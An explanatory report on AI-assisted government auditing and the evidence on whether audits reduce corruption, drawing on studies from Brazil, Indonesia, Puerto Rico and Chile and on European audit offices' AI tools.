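# Can AI-Driven Auditing of Governments Reduce Corruption Without Destabilizing Institutions?

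## What is a government audit, and what does AI change?

In a government audit, someone outside a public office examines its records and spending. Auditors check whether the accounts are accurate, whether officials followed the law and whether the public got value for its money. One reason for audits is corruption, the misuse of public office or public money for private or partisan gain. Examples include a mayor steering a road contract to his brother's firm and a minister spending a school budget on his party's campaign.

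Audit offices have recently begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search budgets, contracts and payments. Software can read far more of these records than any staff of auditors could, which may help reduce corruption. But a government that suddenly exposes many of its own officials, or accuses honest ones, may lose the public's confidence or become unable to run its services. Whether a country can reduce corruption without this damage depends a good deal on how its audits work.

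### Who does the auditing

Internal inspectors are the closest to the officials. They work for the government but outside the office they examine, and they can step in early. In Spanish municipalities, for example, comptrollers check some decisions before the administration acts on them, according to KDZ (2026), an Austrian centre for research on public administration. But internal inspectors often answer to the same political leaders whose departments they inspect.

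*Digital Governance and Technological Innovation in Performance Audits* (Alebrahim, 2026) defines national audit offices, also called supreme audit institutions, as independent national agencies that audit what a government spends and earns. Most report to parliament and can criticise but not punish, though a few, including those of Spain and Morocco, can also recover misused money.

Anti-corruption agencies, such as Lithuania's Special Investigation Service, investigate suspected wrongdoing by particular people. Prosecutors take the resulting cases to court. So a case usually has to pass from the people who find corruption to the people who punish it.

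### One audit from start to finish

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) is a convenient example because its stages are on the public record and its auditors used AI. They examined whether ministers were paying businesses to do what the law already required, and nobody was accused of corruption.

The auditors chose the subject because their office had found in 2024 that larger energy users were complying poorly with a Dutch law requiring them to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. Forecasters had also suggested, in the national Climate and Energy Outlook, that subsidies were going to the same measures. In corruption auditing, a targeted audit examines a government office chosen because auditors think it is at high risk, and a random audit examines one chosen by lottery.

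The full Dutch report, *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026), explains in its methods appendix that the auditors interviewed the ministries and agencies behind 17 schemes. They then compared the measures that received money with the official list of obligatory ones, which gave them an upper limit on the overlap. For a lower limit, they matched recipients' registration numbers and addresses against reports that businesses must file under the energy-saving law. They estimated the overlap for 2023 at between €9.6 million and €51.4 million, out of about €1.1 billion in support. Much of that range comes from missing reports, since only 44% of businesses had met the duty to file in 2023 and software cannot match a business to a report it never filed. *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, by audit team members Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026),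 says the team relied heavily on AI to analyse the data and map the overlap.

The government received the draft report on 21 October 2025, and the minister's reply reached the auditors on 24 November. She welcomed the main recommendation, to stop subsidising obligatory measures unless the support is effective and efficient. She objected to a second recommendation, about the timing of new rules, saying that a fixed four-year cycle left her little room. The audit office published the report on 15 January 2026. The next day, members of parliament from three parties sent the minister written questions, which she answered on 10 February, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house.

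The Dutch case stops there because inefficient spending is not an offence. A corruption case has a further stage, the sanction. The auditors hand their file to an anti-corruption agency or a prosecutor, who has to prove intent as well as irregularity, and a court or disciplinary board then decides. The official may lose their job, repay the money, go to prison or lose the next election. Any of these can take years, and a case can be dropped at each handover.

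### Three jobs for AI

AI can enter this sequence in three places. It can help choose whom to audit, read all the records rather than a sample, and make the decision itself.

Portugal has partly automated the choice of which contracts to examine. *Using digital technology to strengthen oversight of public procurement in Portugal* (Hlacs and Wells, 2025) describes a risk model that the country's Court of Auditors built with NOVA University Lisbon and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The court oversees the accounts of about 6,500 public institutions and reviews some 3,000 contracts a year in advance, so it cannot look closely at everything. The model has 37 risk indicators. About 34 are if-then rules. For example, if a contract is dated before the decision to award it, the model flags the contract as suspicious. Two more are statistical and flag contracts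 whose estimated value is unusually high or low relative to the contractual or base price. Only the remainder uses machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Such models often need labels, which are past cases that someone has marked as corrupt or clean. Most of this "AI" is therefore rules that a clerk could apply by hand. Staff must revise the rules whenever procurement law changes, and the court still has trouble getting some of the data it needs, such as the tax authority's.

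Other kinds of auditor are moving in the same direction. Hlacs and Wells report that the OECD has been helping Belgium's federal internal auditors build a risk model for procurement, and Lithuania's Special Investigation Service build one for corruption and fraud in public spending. A flag from one of these models is a reason to look closer but does not establish guilt.

The Dutch audit illustrates the case for reading everything. Eleven of the 17 schemes had safeguards against paying for obligatory measures, but the auditors did not test whether the safeguards worked in practice, because checking the thousands of recipients would have taken too much labour. Hlacs and Wells expect AI to remove this sort of limit by letting auditors analyse every transaction.

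In *Automated data flow and processing for financial auditing*, for example, Nouakas (2025) describes software at Estonia's audit office that compares the amount of each public contract with the sums actually paid, and checks whether the employees who approved a transaction were at work at the time. It also maps the areas that nobody has audited yet. The software is data analysis more than AI, although the office plans to add AI to it.

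The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, uses AI to sort lists of thousands of EU-funded projects, described in many languages, into categories from which auditors can draw better samples. Emanuele Fossati, its head of AI strategy, describes this work in an issue of the court's journal on AI and the EU's digital transition (European Court of Auditors, 2026). He also describes a pilot AI agent for audits of public procurement. Auditors load it with the relevant laws, manuals and evidence, rewrite their audit questions as instructions, check the answers, and revise the instructions until the answers pass. Fossati calls the early results impressively consistent and correct, but says the effect of AI on audit work is hard to measure cleanly. The Bulgarian National Audit Office has a similar assistant, ODIS, which is to check the legality of procurement procedures from public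 data. ODIS was still in training when the office published *The BNAO Introduces Artificial Intelligence in Public Procurement Audits*.

Estimates of how many audit institutions use AI seem to conflict. Alvar Nõuakas, the Estonian auditor behind the software above, reports in the journal of the European Court of Auditors on a survey of chief information officers in a network of 46 European audit institutions. Only 20% of institutions had built AI into their audit workflows, and over half had plans but had not started. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* (2026) draws on consultations with 15 institutions, 87% of which had at least one AI tool in production, according to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*. The two results are compatible, because a single translation tool counts as "a tool in production"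 and offices that agree to a consultation about AI are probably keener on it than most. Nõuakas attributes the slow uptake to law, confidentiality, habit and a shortage of skills, and he thinks the technology itself is ready.

European audit offices say firmly that they will not let AI make the decisions. The European Court of Auditors' *Artificial Intelligence strategy* for 2026 to 2030 provides for agents that carry out predefined tasks, such as consistency checks, under human supervision and without replacing professional judgement. This division is less clear in practice. Andreas Braun and Hazal Kantarci of the accounting firm PwC, writing in the same journal issue as Fossati, point to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even against the evidence. Experts show it as much as novices do, and training does not remove it. An inspector who has four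 hundred flags to clear by Friday and signs every one has left the decision to the software, even if the rules say the inspector decides.

### When an official is deterred

Catching corrupt officials is only part of the point of an audit. The larger hope is deterrence, a reduction in corruption that comes from fear of being caught and punished. Economists usually put the condition this way, following Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s: an official is deterred when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. That chance is itself a product of three others:

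chance of punishment = chance of being audited × chance of being detected if audited × chance of being punished if detected

Suppose a country has 1,000 corrupt officials, each of whom can gain €10,000 from a rigged contract. Auditors examine 4% of them and detect the corruption in half of those audits, and 20% of the detected cases end in punishment. Each official's chance of punishment is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4%, so four of the thousand are punished. To deter the rest, the penalty would have to be as bad for each of them as losing more than €2.5 million, counting prison, disgrace and the lost career as well as any fine.

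Now let AI read every record, and suppose that it detects 80% of the corruption there.

| Invented case | Audited | Detected if audited | Punished if detected | Chance of punishment | Punished, out of 1,000 | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors reach a few offices | 4% | 50% | 20% | 0.4% | 4 | €2,500,000 |
| AI reads everything, courts keep up | 100% | 80% | 20% | 16% | 160 | €62,500 |
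| AI reads everything, courts do not | 100% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 8 | €1,250,000 |

If the courts keep up with the extra cases, the chance of punishment rises fortyfold, from 0.4% to 16%. But they would have to punish 160 officials instead of four, and it is far from obvious that they could, or that the government of the day would want them to. If only 1% of detected cases end in punishment, the chance is 0.8%, and nearly all the gain is lost. If the courts can still manage only four cases, the chance stays at 0.4%, even though the software has found 800 officials.

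There is also a limit to how far better detection can raise the chance of punishment. Even with perfect coverage and detection, that chance would only equal the share of detected cases that end in punishment. Choosing targets better and reading records more fully can improve coverage and detection, but only the third job, the decision, affects that share. I expect a government disappointed with a detection system it has bought to be tempted to have AI make the decision too, which is where a mistake does the most harm to an honest official.

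Deterrence depends on what officials believe, so a system they have not heard of does not deter them. Researchers have tested whether audits deter corruption by assigning them at random, which separates the effect of an audit from the reasons for choosing an office. Officials can also respond by shifting their corruption to forms that auditors do not examine, for instance from inflated invoices to cash. This shift, called displacement, lowers the chance of detection even if the software stays the same.

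### Mistakes, and what counts as instability

Flags are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 20 of an office's 1,000 contracts are corrupt. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are corrupt, is then 2%. A tool flags 50 contracts, and ten of them are corrupt. The other 40 are false positives, meaning honest cases that were flagged. The tool's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are corrupt, is 20%. It has still found half of the corrupt contracts, the same detection rate as the human auditors in the table. An official can therefore learn little from a high detection rate about the odds that a flag against him is deserved, and those odds get worse as corruption gets rarer.

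Institutional stability is a vaguer notion, and people on both sides of the argument stretch it. Here it means four things that researchers can measure:

- public trust, which surveys record;
- orderly elections, held on time and with results that the losers accept;
- the absence of violent unrest;
- the government's ability to keep spending its budget and delivering services.

A corrupt mayor losing office after an audit is not a sign of instability under this definition, because elections are meant to let voters remove officials. A town is unstable under this definition if its officials are so afraid of being flagged that they stop signing contracts, even if nobody protests.

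The four measures can change independently, and AI could disrupt them in different ways. One is a transparency shock, a sudden release of information about officials' wrongdoing through an audit, a leak, a prosecution or new media. Another is selective targeting, in which those in charge direct audits or punishment at some groups of officials for reasons other than their risk of corruption. A third is capture, in which the people whom an auditing body or tool is meant to check gain control of it. A captured tool may produce very few flags and no unrest, so a country can look stable on most of these measures while its audits have stopped working.

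## Do audits reduce corruption?

Most of the good evidence on audits of officials comes from random audits in a single country, Brazil.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazilian municipalities run schools, clinics and sanitation, largely on federal money. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began auditing how they spent it, choosing municipalities by a public draw held alongside the national lottery in Brasília. Avis, Ferraz and Finan count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015 in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (working paper 2016, journal version 2018). Nearly all municipalities with up to 500,000 people were eligible. A draw usually picked 60, and the chance of selection averaged 1.3% per draw.

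After a draw, CGU headquarters randomly selects projects, such as a school building or a purchase of medicine, from the previous three or four years of transfers. Ten to 15 auditors then spend one or two weeks in the municipality, where they go through the accounts and check, for example, that a school was built. The CGU publishes the report online and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local council. The auditors win their posts in a competitive examination, earn good salaries and work in teams, which makes them harder to bribe.

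The CGU grades each irregularity by seriousness. Avis and his co-authors count moderate and severe irregularities as corruption and procedural ones as mismanagement. In Chaval, in the state of Ceará, auditors checking school buses found that a representative of the mayor had withdrawn R$1,200 without showing how he spent it, which they graded moderate. They also found a transport contract with a firm that did not match the original proposal, which they graded severe. Neither finding proves that anybody pocketed the money, so this is a fairly broad measure of corruption.

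The lottery drew 272 municipalities more than once. Any later draw therefore included some places that had already been audited and some that had not, and within a state only chance decided which were which. Lower corruption in the previously audited group could thus be attributed to the earlier audit. Both groups faced the same odds of a future audit, so the comparison measures the added effect of having been audited and leaves out any effect the lottery had on all municipalities.

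Audits of Brazilian municipalities reduced acts of corruption by about 8%, with no detectable change in mismanagement. The true effect may be larger, because news of an audit also reached neighbouring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Where there was no local media, a neighbour's audit made no difference. The estimated saving is R$355,000 per municipality per year, assuming that stolen money falls in proportion to the number of irregularities.

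An audit also raised the likelihood of legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for corruption, by 20%. About 2.6% of unaudited municipalities saw legal action in a given year, and an audit added half a percentage point. Nearly all of the increase came in municipalities with a judicial district, where the likelihood rose by 35%, while the increase in other municipalities was indistinguishable from zero.

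### Why the authors credit legal risk

Audits might reduce corruption because voters remove the most corrupt mayors, because mayors fear losing elections, or because mayors fear other consequences. Avis and colleagues looked at mayors who faced two audits within one term and found 12.7% less corruption than in places audited for the first time. Voters removing mayors could not explain this difference, since there was no election between the two audits. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, seemed to respond about as much as first-term mayors, although that estimate is imprecise.

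They then fitted a model. In it, the corruption to expect from a first-term mayor is

γ − γβχη(γ/2 + E)

Here γ is how much he would steal if elections did not matter, and it falls when he expects more harm from prosecution or disgrace. The other terms give the reduction caused by his fear of losing office: χ is the chance that voters learn what he took, η is how strongly the election result responds, E is the value he places on holding office, and β is the weight he gives to the future. Using 319 audits from the run-up to the 2012 elections, the paper estimates that χ was roughly zero everywhere, while γ was lower in places with an earlier audit. It therefore attributes 94% of the reduction to consequences other than losing an election.

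This finding is less certain than the 8% estimate. The difference in γ is significant only at the 10% level, and γ combines the effects of prison, reputation and the mayor's guess about the next audit. The rise in legal action makes prosecution the most likely contributor, but nobody has measured its share.

In the model's simulations, a 5% rise in the non-electoral costs of corruption reduces corruption by about 20%, while a five-percentage-point rise in detection reduces it by 9% for first-term mayors and 1% for second-term mayors. Detection here means detection by voters. If mayors expect more audits, and more prosecutions as a result, the model treats this as a rise in non-electoral costs (a lower γ). The simulations therefore give good reason not to rely on elections alone, but little reason to avoid more audits.

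### A year's warning

*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2011; revised version published 2018) tested the threat of an audit rather than the experience of one, in an experiment designed with the CGU. In May 2009 the CGU publicly drew 120 municipalities, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to the mayors. This raised the annual chance of an audit in those municipalities from about 5% to 25%. The CGU audited the 30 in 2010, and the comparison group was municipalities from its ordinary draws.

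| Activity | Under ordinary audit risk | Effect of the higher risk | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 18% of audited money involved in corruption | Down about 10 points | Prison, fines, loss of job |
| Health services | About half of households visited less than monthly, as the rules require | None found | Loss of job |
| Cash transfers to poor families | 14% of households paid the wrong amount for their income | None found | Loss of the benefit, perhaps an administrative penalty |

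Procurement corruption here covers sham tenders, contracts steered to favoured firms, unjustified payments, and purchases that officials split up to avoid open competition. Nearly all the reduction came in purchases where officials could restrict who could bid. Open auctions already had less corruption and changed little.

Litschig and Zamboni attribute the difference between procurement, health services and cash transfers to what happens after an audit. Procurement officials have to document every step, so an audit produces evidence that a court can use, and the penalties are severe. In health services, an auditor cannot settle the matter if a patient says the clinic was shut on Tuesday and the nurse says it was open. Cash transfers were mostly in order already, probably because programme managers and neighbours can see how many children a family has without federal auditors. The health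 estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for missed visits runs from 21 points better to 21 points worse, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The ten-point figure depends on an assumption. Auditors gave no amount for about three-quarters of procurement irregularities, so Litschig and Zamboni counted the whole sum under inspection as "involved" in those cases. Where auditors did state an amount, it averaged 40% of the sum inspected. Without the assumption, the difference is similar in relative size but no longer statistically significant. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption, which does not require estimating amounts, fell by about 15 points, from 32%.

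Officials may also have hidden their corruption better or moved it to money that the CGU does not audit. The researchers cannot rule out either possibility, but corruption also fell when they counted only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as the use of an unduly restrictive type of tender.

The experiment's 24 extra audits cost about $50,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. Even if only a tenth of the money involved in corruption had been stolen, the saving would be about $6 million. Litschig and Zamboni still do not recommend the same for all of Brazil, because the higher audit risk lasted one year and officials might adapt to a permanent increase.

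### An audit for every road

Software that reads every record would raise audit coverage by much more than an increase from 5% to 25%. The closest test in the literature is a field experiment in Java in 2003 and 2004, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007). It covered 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant of around $8,800. The national audit agency normally audited 4% of such projects. After the villages had their money but before building began, officials told 283 of them that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

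Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate the road's cost and compared it with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

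In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain of one. The gap is between five and nine percentage points, depending on the statistical controls and whether culverts and retaining walls are included, and Olken settles on about eight. Nearly all of the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices, which makes sense because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but checking how much was used means digging up the road.

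Even when the chance of an audit rose 25-fold, roughly 70% of the missing spending remained. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, and villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing. But the problems were mostly procedural: daily ledgers kept wrongly in half the villages, tender rules broken in 38%, and too few receipts in 17%. A missing receipt is suspicious but not enough for a conviction, and prosecutions of village officials were rare anyway. Officials mainly had to fear the village meeting, and sometimes the next election. The audits worked best where the village head was up for election within two years.

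The audits were still worth the money. Each cost $335, and Olken adds $165 for the economic drag of the extra taxes and for the villagers' time. He values the better roads and higher wages at $1,213. He then subtracts the $468 that officials no longer stole, because they too would have spent it, leaving a net gain of $245 per village. Few governments would count corrupt officials' lost income as a cost, and without that deduction the net gain is $713.

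Official audits may partly replace villagers' own monitoring. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials account for the money, and found little effect on average. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed his experiment and found that villagers' monitoring did substantially reduce missing spending, but only in villages without an audit. If they are right, an AI auditor that villagers trusted to monitor spending would also partly replace their own scrutiny.

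### When officials know the date

Puerto Rico's comptroller has audited the island's 78 municipalities in a fixed order since the 1950s, each once every three to six years, so mayors can roughly predict their next audit. The schedule determines whether a report comes out before or after an election, and *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) uses this accidental timing to compare otherwise similar municipalities.

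Corruption was an estimated 67% lower in the short run where the audit report came out before an election, a far larger difference than any found in Brazil. But in later audit rounds, these municipalities were no less corrupt than the rest, even though their mayors had won re-election more often. Bobonis et al. conclude that the audits helped voters choose politicians who respond to scrutiny but remain corruptible.

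This does not contradict the Brazilian result, because a lottery leaves no period when officials know they won't be audited. Continuous monitoring by software leaves none either, which is an advantage as long as officials cannot learn what the software overlooks. But effects can fade even under steady monitoring. Litschig and Zamboni cite a study of public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where the city began to monitor the prices they paid for basic supplies. Prices fell by 15% at first, but nine months into the crackdown the reduction had shrunk to 10%.

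In Puerto Rico, Bobonis, Kessler and Zhao (2023) found more corruption in municipalities whose neighbours had recently had a pre-election audit. In *Norms of Corruption in Politicians' Malfeasance*, they explain that mayors care what their peers think, so having mostly corrupt peers encourages corruption. About 64% of the audits they studied had found corruption. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the February draft, exposure to audits in two-thirds of the adjacent municipalities is associated with a 10% increase in all reported corruption and a 34% increase in corruption by mayors and vice-mayors. By July, in *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023), the second figure was 51%. These estimates are too uncertain to base a policy on, but they are evidence against assuming that Brazil's helpful spillovers would occur everywhere.

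### What happened to the officials

Ferrali and Kim (2021), in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, followed about 276,000 senior municipal officials below the mayor, such as cabinet members and directors, in 1,121 Brazilian municipalities that the CGU audited between 2006 and 2015. They compared municipalities that had been audited with those that had not yet been. Dismissals and departures were no higher after an audit, even where the auditors had found the most corruption. The only improvement, which lasted four or five years, was a gain of about 5% in management practices in the most corrupt municipalities.

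Brazilian mayors hand out posts as patronage, and in an average year 30% of the officials in the sample left and another 22% lost their jobs. The study found that an audit did not make officials more likely to lose their jobs. But with so much turnover the estimates are noisy, and a rise of a few percent in dismissals could have gone undetected.

Optimistically, the lottery may have deterred officials so well that there was little misconduct left to dismiss anyone for. Ferrali and Kim's method cannot rule this out. Officials stayed in their jobs far more than their pay would predict, as if the job carried an extra benefit worth about 90% of the median salary. That benefit could be the satisfaction of public service or bribes, and career records do not distinguish the two.

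But the audit reports make the optimistic version hard to believe. In the same sample, auditors found an average of 48 intermediate and eight serious faults per municipality, too many for a workforce deterred by audits. An 8% reduction after a first audit also means that a second audit still finds 92% as much corruption as in a place new to auditing. A more modest version remains plausible, in which audits restrain mayors, whom the police and the courts pursue, but have much less effect on the people under them. The CGU cannot punish anybody. Only the municipal government can dismiss its staff, and a mayor who shared in a scheme has good reason not to.

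Ferrali and Kim also simulated what would help if the programme was ineffective. They estimate that it reduced theft by less than two percentage points compared with no audits. Making dismissal certain for any corrupt official whom an audit reached would reduce theft by 12 to 25 points, depending on what the unexplained benefit is. But raising the frequency of audits, the chance that an audit leads to dismissal, and the clean-up afterwards to a modest 25% each would reduce theft more than certain dismissal alone. The simulation assumes a lot about how officials think, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formula for the chance of punishment.

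### What detection cannot supply

J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* (2020), a review by a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reaches a more positive conclusion. It covers 20 randomized evaluations and one quasi-experiment, and finds that audits tend to work, especially where governments can enforce penalties, the results are widely publicised and auditors have reason to be honest. However, most of the trials concern taxpayers and private firms, and only seven of the 20 concern audits of governments. Five of those seven come from Brazil's programme. The evidence that audits restrain officials is good, but it comes largely from Brazil, which has well-paid auditors and functioning federal prosecutors.

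Audits by people already show several reasons why better detection by AI may not bring more punishment.

More audit findings do not necessarily mean more proof of corruption. Most of what auditors found in Java was procedural, such as a ledger out of order or a tender that skipped a step. Software finds these problems well, but finding ten times as many would not have given prosecutors ten times as many cases. In Brazil, procurement documents could themselves show that a tender was a sham, and AI should help most where such evidence exists. Misconduct that leaves no record still requires physical inspection, such as visiting a clinic to see whether it is open or digging up a road.

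Audits also need a court if they are to lead to legal action. In Brazil, the same auditors using the same methods prompted more legal action where there was a judicial district and practically none where there was not. A government that pays to detect corruption in places without working courts should expect practically no legal action to follow.

Even when software flags suspected corruption, the people who decide which flags to pursue can be bribed. J-PAL describes an experiment in India, where industrial plants had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors, and the reports were often false. When the auditors became independent of the plants, their reports grew more accurate and the plants polluted less. In Pakistan, tax inspectors who earned a share of what they collected increased revenue growth by 46%, but they also took more in bribes because they had more to threaten people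 with. An inspector holding a list of flagged officials has much the same leverage.

Detection can also stop working when the officials responsible for acting on the findings turn against it. Litschig and Zamboni describe a programme in an Indian state in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but administrators then undermined the programme from within, and 18 months after it began it had no effect.

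## How do officials change their behaviour when audited?

Officials who expect an audit may become more honest. They may also move their corruption to something auditors do not examine, choose the procedures auditors check least, or delay decisions so that there is less to find. Honest officials who fear being penalized for a mistake also have reason to do the last two. Researchers have found signs of all these responses, and also cases in which audits improved conduct that nobody was checking.

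### Jobs for relatives

Displacement is hard to study because the corruption moves to places where nobody is measuring it. Olken's road experiment in Java found one form of it. The auditors examined the accounts and inspected the road but did not look into who had worked on it, which Olken measured with a household survey. About 30% of households had a member with paid work on the road. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely.

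Project heads facing audits seem to have hired relatives out of nepotism rather than because they trusted them to do the job properly. If trust were the reason, villagers with many social ties should have gained work too, and they did not. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls this evidence only suggestive. Even if it was nepotism, the villages probably benefited overall, because paying a relative to spread gravel does more for a road than paying for gravel that never arrives.

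Monitoring by villagers had a similarly narrow effect. Olken's invitations to the village meetings reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, but they had little effect overall and did not change missing materials, which made up a much larger share of the cost. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials than about the missing wages. Olken tentatively suggests that workers came to the meetings and defended their own pay.

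### Contractors who move to the next town

When a contractor's friends at the town hall become cautious, the firm can look for corrupt business in towns where officials are less worried. Lichand and Fernandes (2019), in *The Dark Side of the Contract*, looked for this in records of municipal contracts in the Brazilian state of São Paulo from 2011 to 2015. They sorted the contracts by whether the town, the firm or both had already experienced one of the CGU's random audits. A firm counted as audited if it held a contract in any town when that town was audited.

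| Who had experienced an audit | Share of contracts | Spending per contract, federal and state money | Spending per contract, town's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.9% | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Only the town | 1.4% | Down 12.6% | Down 43.4% |
| Only the firm | 44.7% | Up 23.0% | Up 8.6% |
| Both | 24.9% | Down 9.1% | No significant change |

Over-invoicing, which Lichand and Fernandes measure as billing above the budgeted amount, followed the same pattern. It became less likely where only the town had been audited and more likely where only the firm had. Audits appear to reduce the probability of over-invoicing by about 6% if the firms that moved are excluded, but the probability rises by 0.65%, practically no change, if they are included. If that is right, the 8% reduction that Avis and colleagues found across Brazil is too high, because some of the corruption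 had moved into the towns they used for comparison.

But the evidence for this is weaker than the audit lottery suggests. Only 1.4% of contracts involve a town that has experienced an audit and a firm that has not, so there is little data on the effect of the town's experience alone. The CGU also picks towns at random, but a firm's exposure to audits depends on where it has contracts. A firm with contracts in 40 towns is far more likely to have been exposed than a firm with contracts in one, and it probably wins bigger contracts anyway. The main estimates adjust for features of the town but not of the firm. I think displacement by contractors is likely, but its size is unknown.

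Officials can also suspend misconduct until inspectors leave. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied month-long environmental inspections of Chinese cities in 2016 and 2017. Sulphur dioxide at coal power plants fell by 25–27% during the inspections and rose again afterwards. The study concerns pollution rather than corruption, but a temporary audit gives corrupt officials the same reason to wait until it ends.

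### When good behaviour spreads

Audits of spending could shift corruption into hiring. Brazilian mayors must fill most posts by competitive examination but can make some appointments at their own discretion, and the CGU's auditors checked federal money, not hiring. A mayor who could no longer inflate invoices might have rewarded his supporters with jobs instead.

Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020), in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, found the reverse. They compared 471 municipalities that the CGU had audited by the end of 2004 with about 4,900 that it had not. Over the next four years, the audited municipalities had about 12% fewer discretionary employees per resident and about 6% fewer employees overall, or about 60 people in a typical municipality. An index of local employment, education and health did not change. Lauletta and colleagues conclude that audited towns provided the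 same services with fewer staff, saving about R$1.5 million each per year in wages, and that different kinds of corruption can rise and fall together. The index is broad, though, so a town could lose many clerks before the index showed any harm.

This finding is consistent with Ferrali and Kim's finding that audits did not cause senior officials to lose their jobs. A mayor can shrink a payroll by not replacing people who leave. It is harder to reconcile with a 2021 study by Gonzales, which found that the number of public employees rose after audits. Gonzales used data from 2007 to 2015, when mayors may have reacted differently because they were already familiar with the lottery.

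Kömel (2023) found in *Monitoring and Delivering* that after an audit, the dropout rate in municipal elementary and middle schools fell by 0.37 percentage points, about a tenth of its average level, or roughly one fewer dropout per school every two years. The fall was concentrated where auditors had found more irregularities and where more families depended on Bolsa Família, a cash benefit that requires children to attend school.

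Auditors directly checked Bolsa Família and school programmes, so this improvement was in something they examined. It is good evidence that audits can help the public as well as save money, but weaker evidence about activities auditors don't check. Kömel found no gains in test scores, school buildings or hospital procedures. He suggests that an audit improves a service only if corruption was harming it, auditors can detect the failure, the service depends on the government's accountability, and the government can change it within a few years.

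### The firms in the reports

The CGU's reports also name the firms involved in irregularities. In *Revealing Corruption*, Colonnelli, Lagaras and colleagues (2022) collected these names from 1,881 reports and compared the firms with others of similar size in the same sector. They studied only firms based outside the audited towns, so that the audit's effect on the local economy would not distort the comparison.

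The exposed firms lost public contracts. Yet over the next three years their workforces grew 4.8% more than those of the comparison firms. To explain this, the researchers read the cases and sorted the firms by what they had done:

- Some were victims, such as firms that seem to have lost a rigged tender. They grew.
- Some took part in an irregularity, such as an inflated invoice, but delivered what they had sold. They grew as well.
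- Some took the money and delivered badly or not at all. They shrank considerably.

Exposed firms also borrowed and invested more, and their workers were no more likely to lose their jobs or take a pay cut. Colonnelli and colleagues think dealing with corrupt town halls had held many of these firms back, and that losing the contracts pushed them to compete for private customers. The lottery made the timing of exposure random, but the researchers chose the comparison firms by matching, so some of the gap could come from exposed firms that were about to grow anyway.

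All three groups of firms lost public contracts, including the victims. Town halls evidently avoided any firm named in a report, whatever it had done. A government that published thousands of AI flags with firms' names could therefore cut honest suppliers out of public work, even if nobody was convicted.

### Why Chilean buyers avoided auctions

Chilean public bodies buy mainly through open auctions, in which any qualified firm can bid, and through direct contracts with a supplier they choose. The government had been promoting auctions because they are more transparent and competitive, but Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits led buyers to shift from auctions toward direct contracts.

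The study uses a regression discontinuity design, in which a cutoff substitutes for a lottery. In 2011 and 2012 Chile's comptroller scored each public body on its size and complexity, and divided those of medium risk into three groups by score. A body just above a cutoff was much like one just below it, but was about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. Any sudden difference in their later purchasing could therefore be attributed to the extra audits. Officials could not manipulate the scores because nobody outside a small team knew they existed.

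Just above the cutoffs, the share of spending that went through auctions was seven to nine percentage points lower than just below them, and the share that went through direct contracts was six to eight points higher. Crossing a cutoff led to an extra audit for only a minority of bodies, so the effect of an audit itself must be several times larger, but the data are too noisy to estimate how much. Officials justified more than half of the shift to direct contracts as an "emergency", the justification that the comptroller's staff trusted least. Total spending did not fall. Fewer purchases attracted more than three bidders, more contracts went to small firms, local firms and existing suppliers, and prices seem to have risen.

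To find the cause, the researchers had the comptroller carry out extra audits in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts. Auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many infractions, because the audit rules had 53 possible checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. The difference was concentrated in how contracts were awarded, where the two procedures differ most, rather than in how goods were delivered, which is much the same under both.

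More checks mean more trouble even for an honest buyer. If the chance of a mistake at each step is p and there are n steps, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a buyer has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step. The chance of making at least one mistake is about 10% with five steps and about 66% with 53. A direct contract is safer for the buyer, even if it is worse for the public.

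Formal penalties for infractions were rare, but officials had to explain themselves to their superiors, and some described this as painful and bad for their careers. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. The survey gave little evidence that audits had left officials too busy to run auctions. The shift away from auctions was about half as large in the second year, partly because other bodies were also being audited by then and word was spreading.

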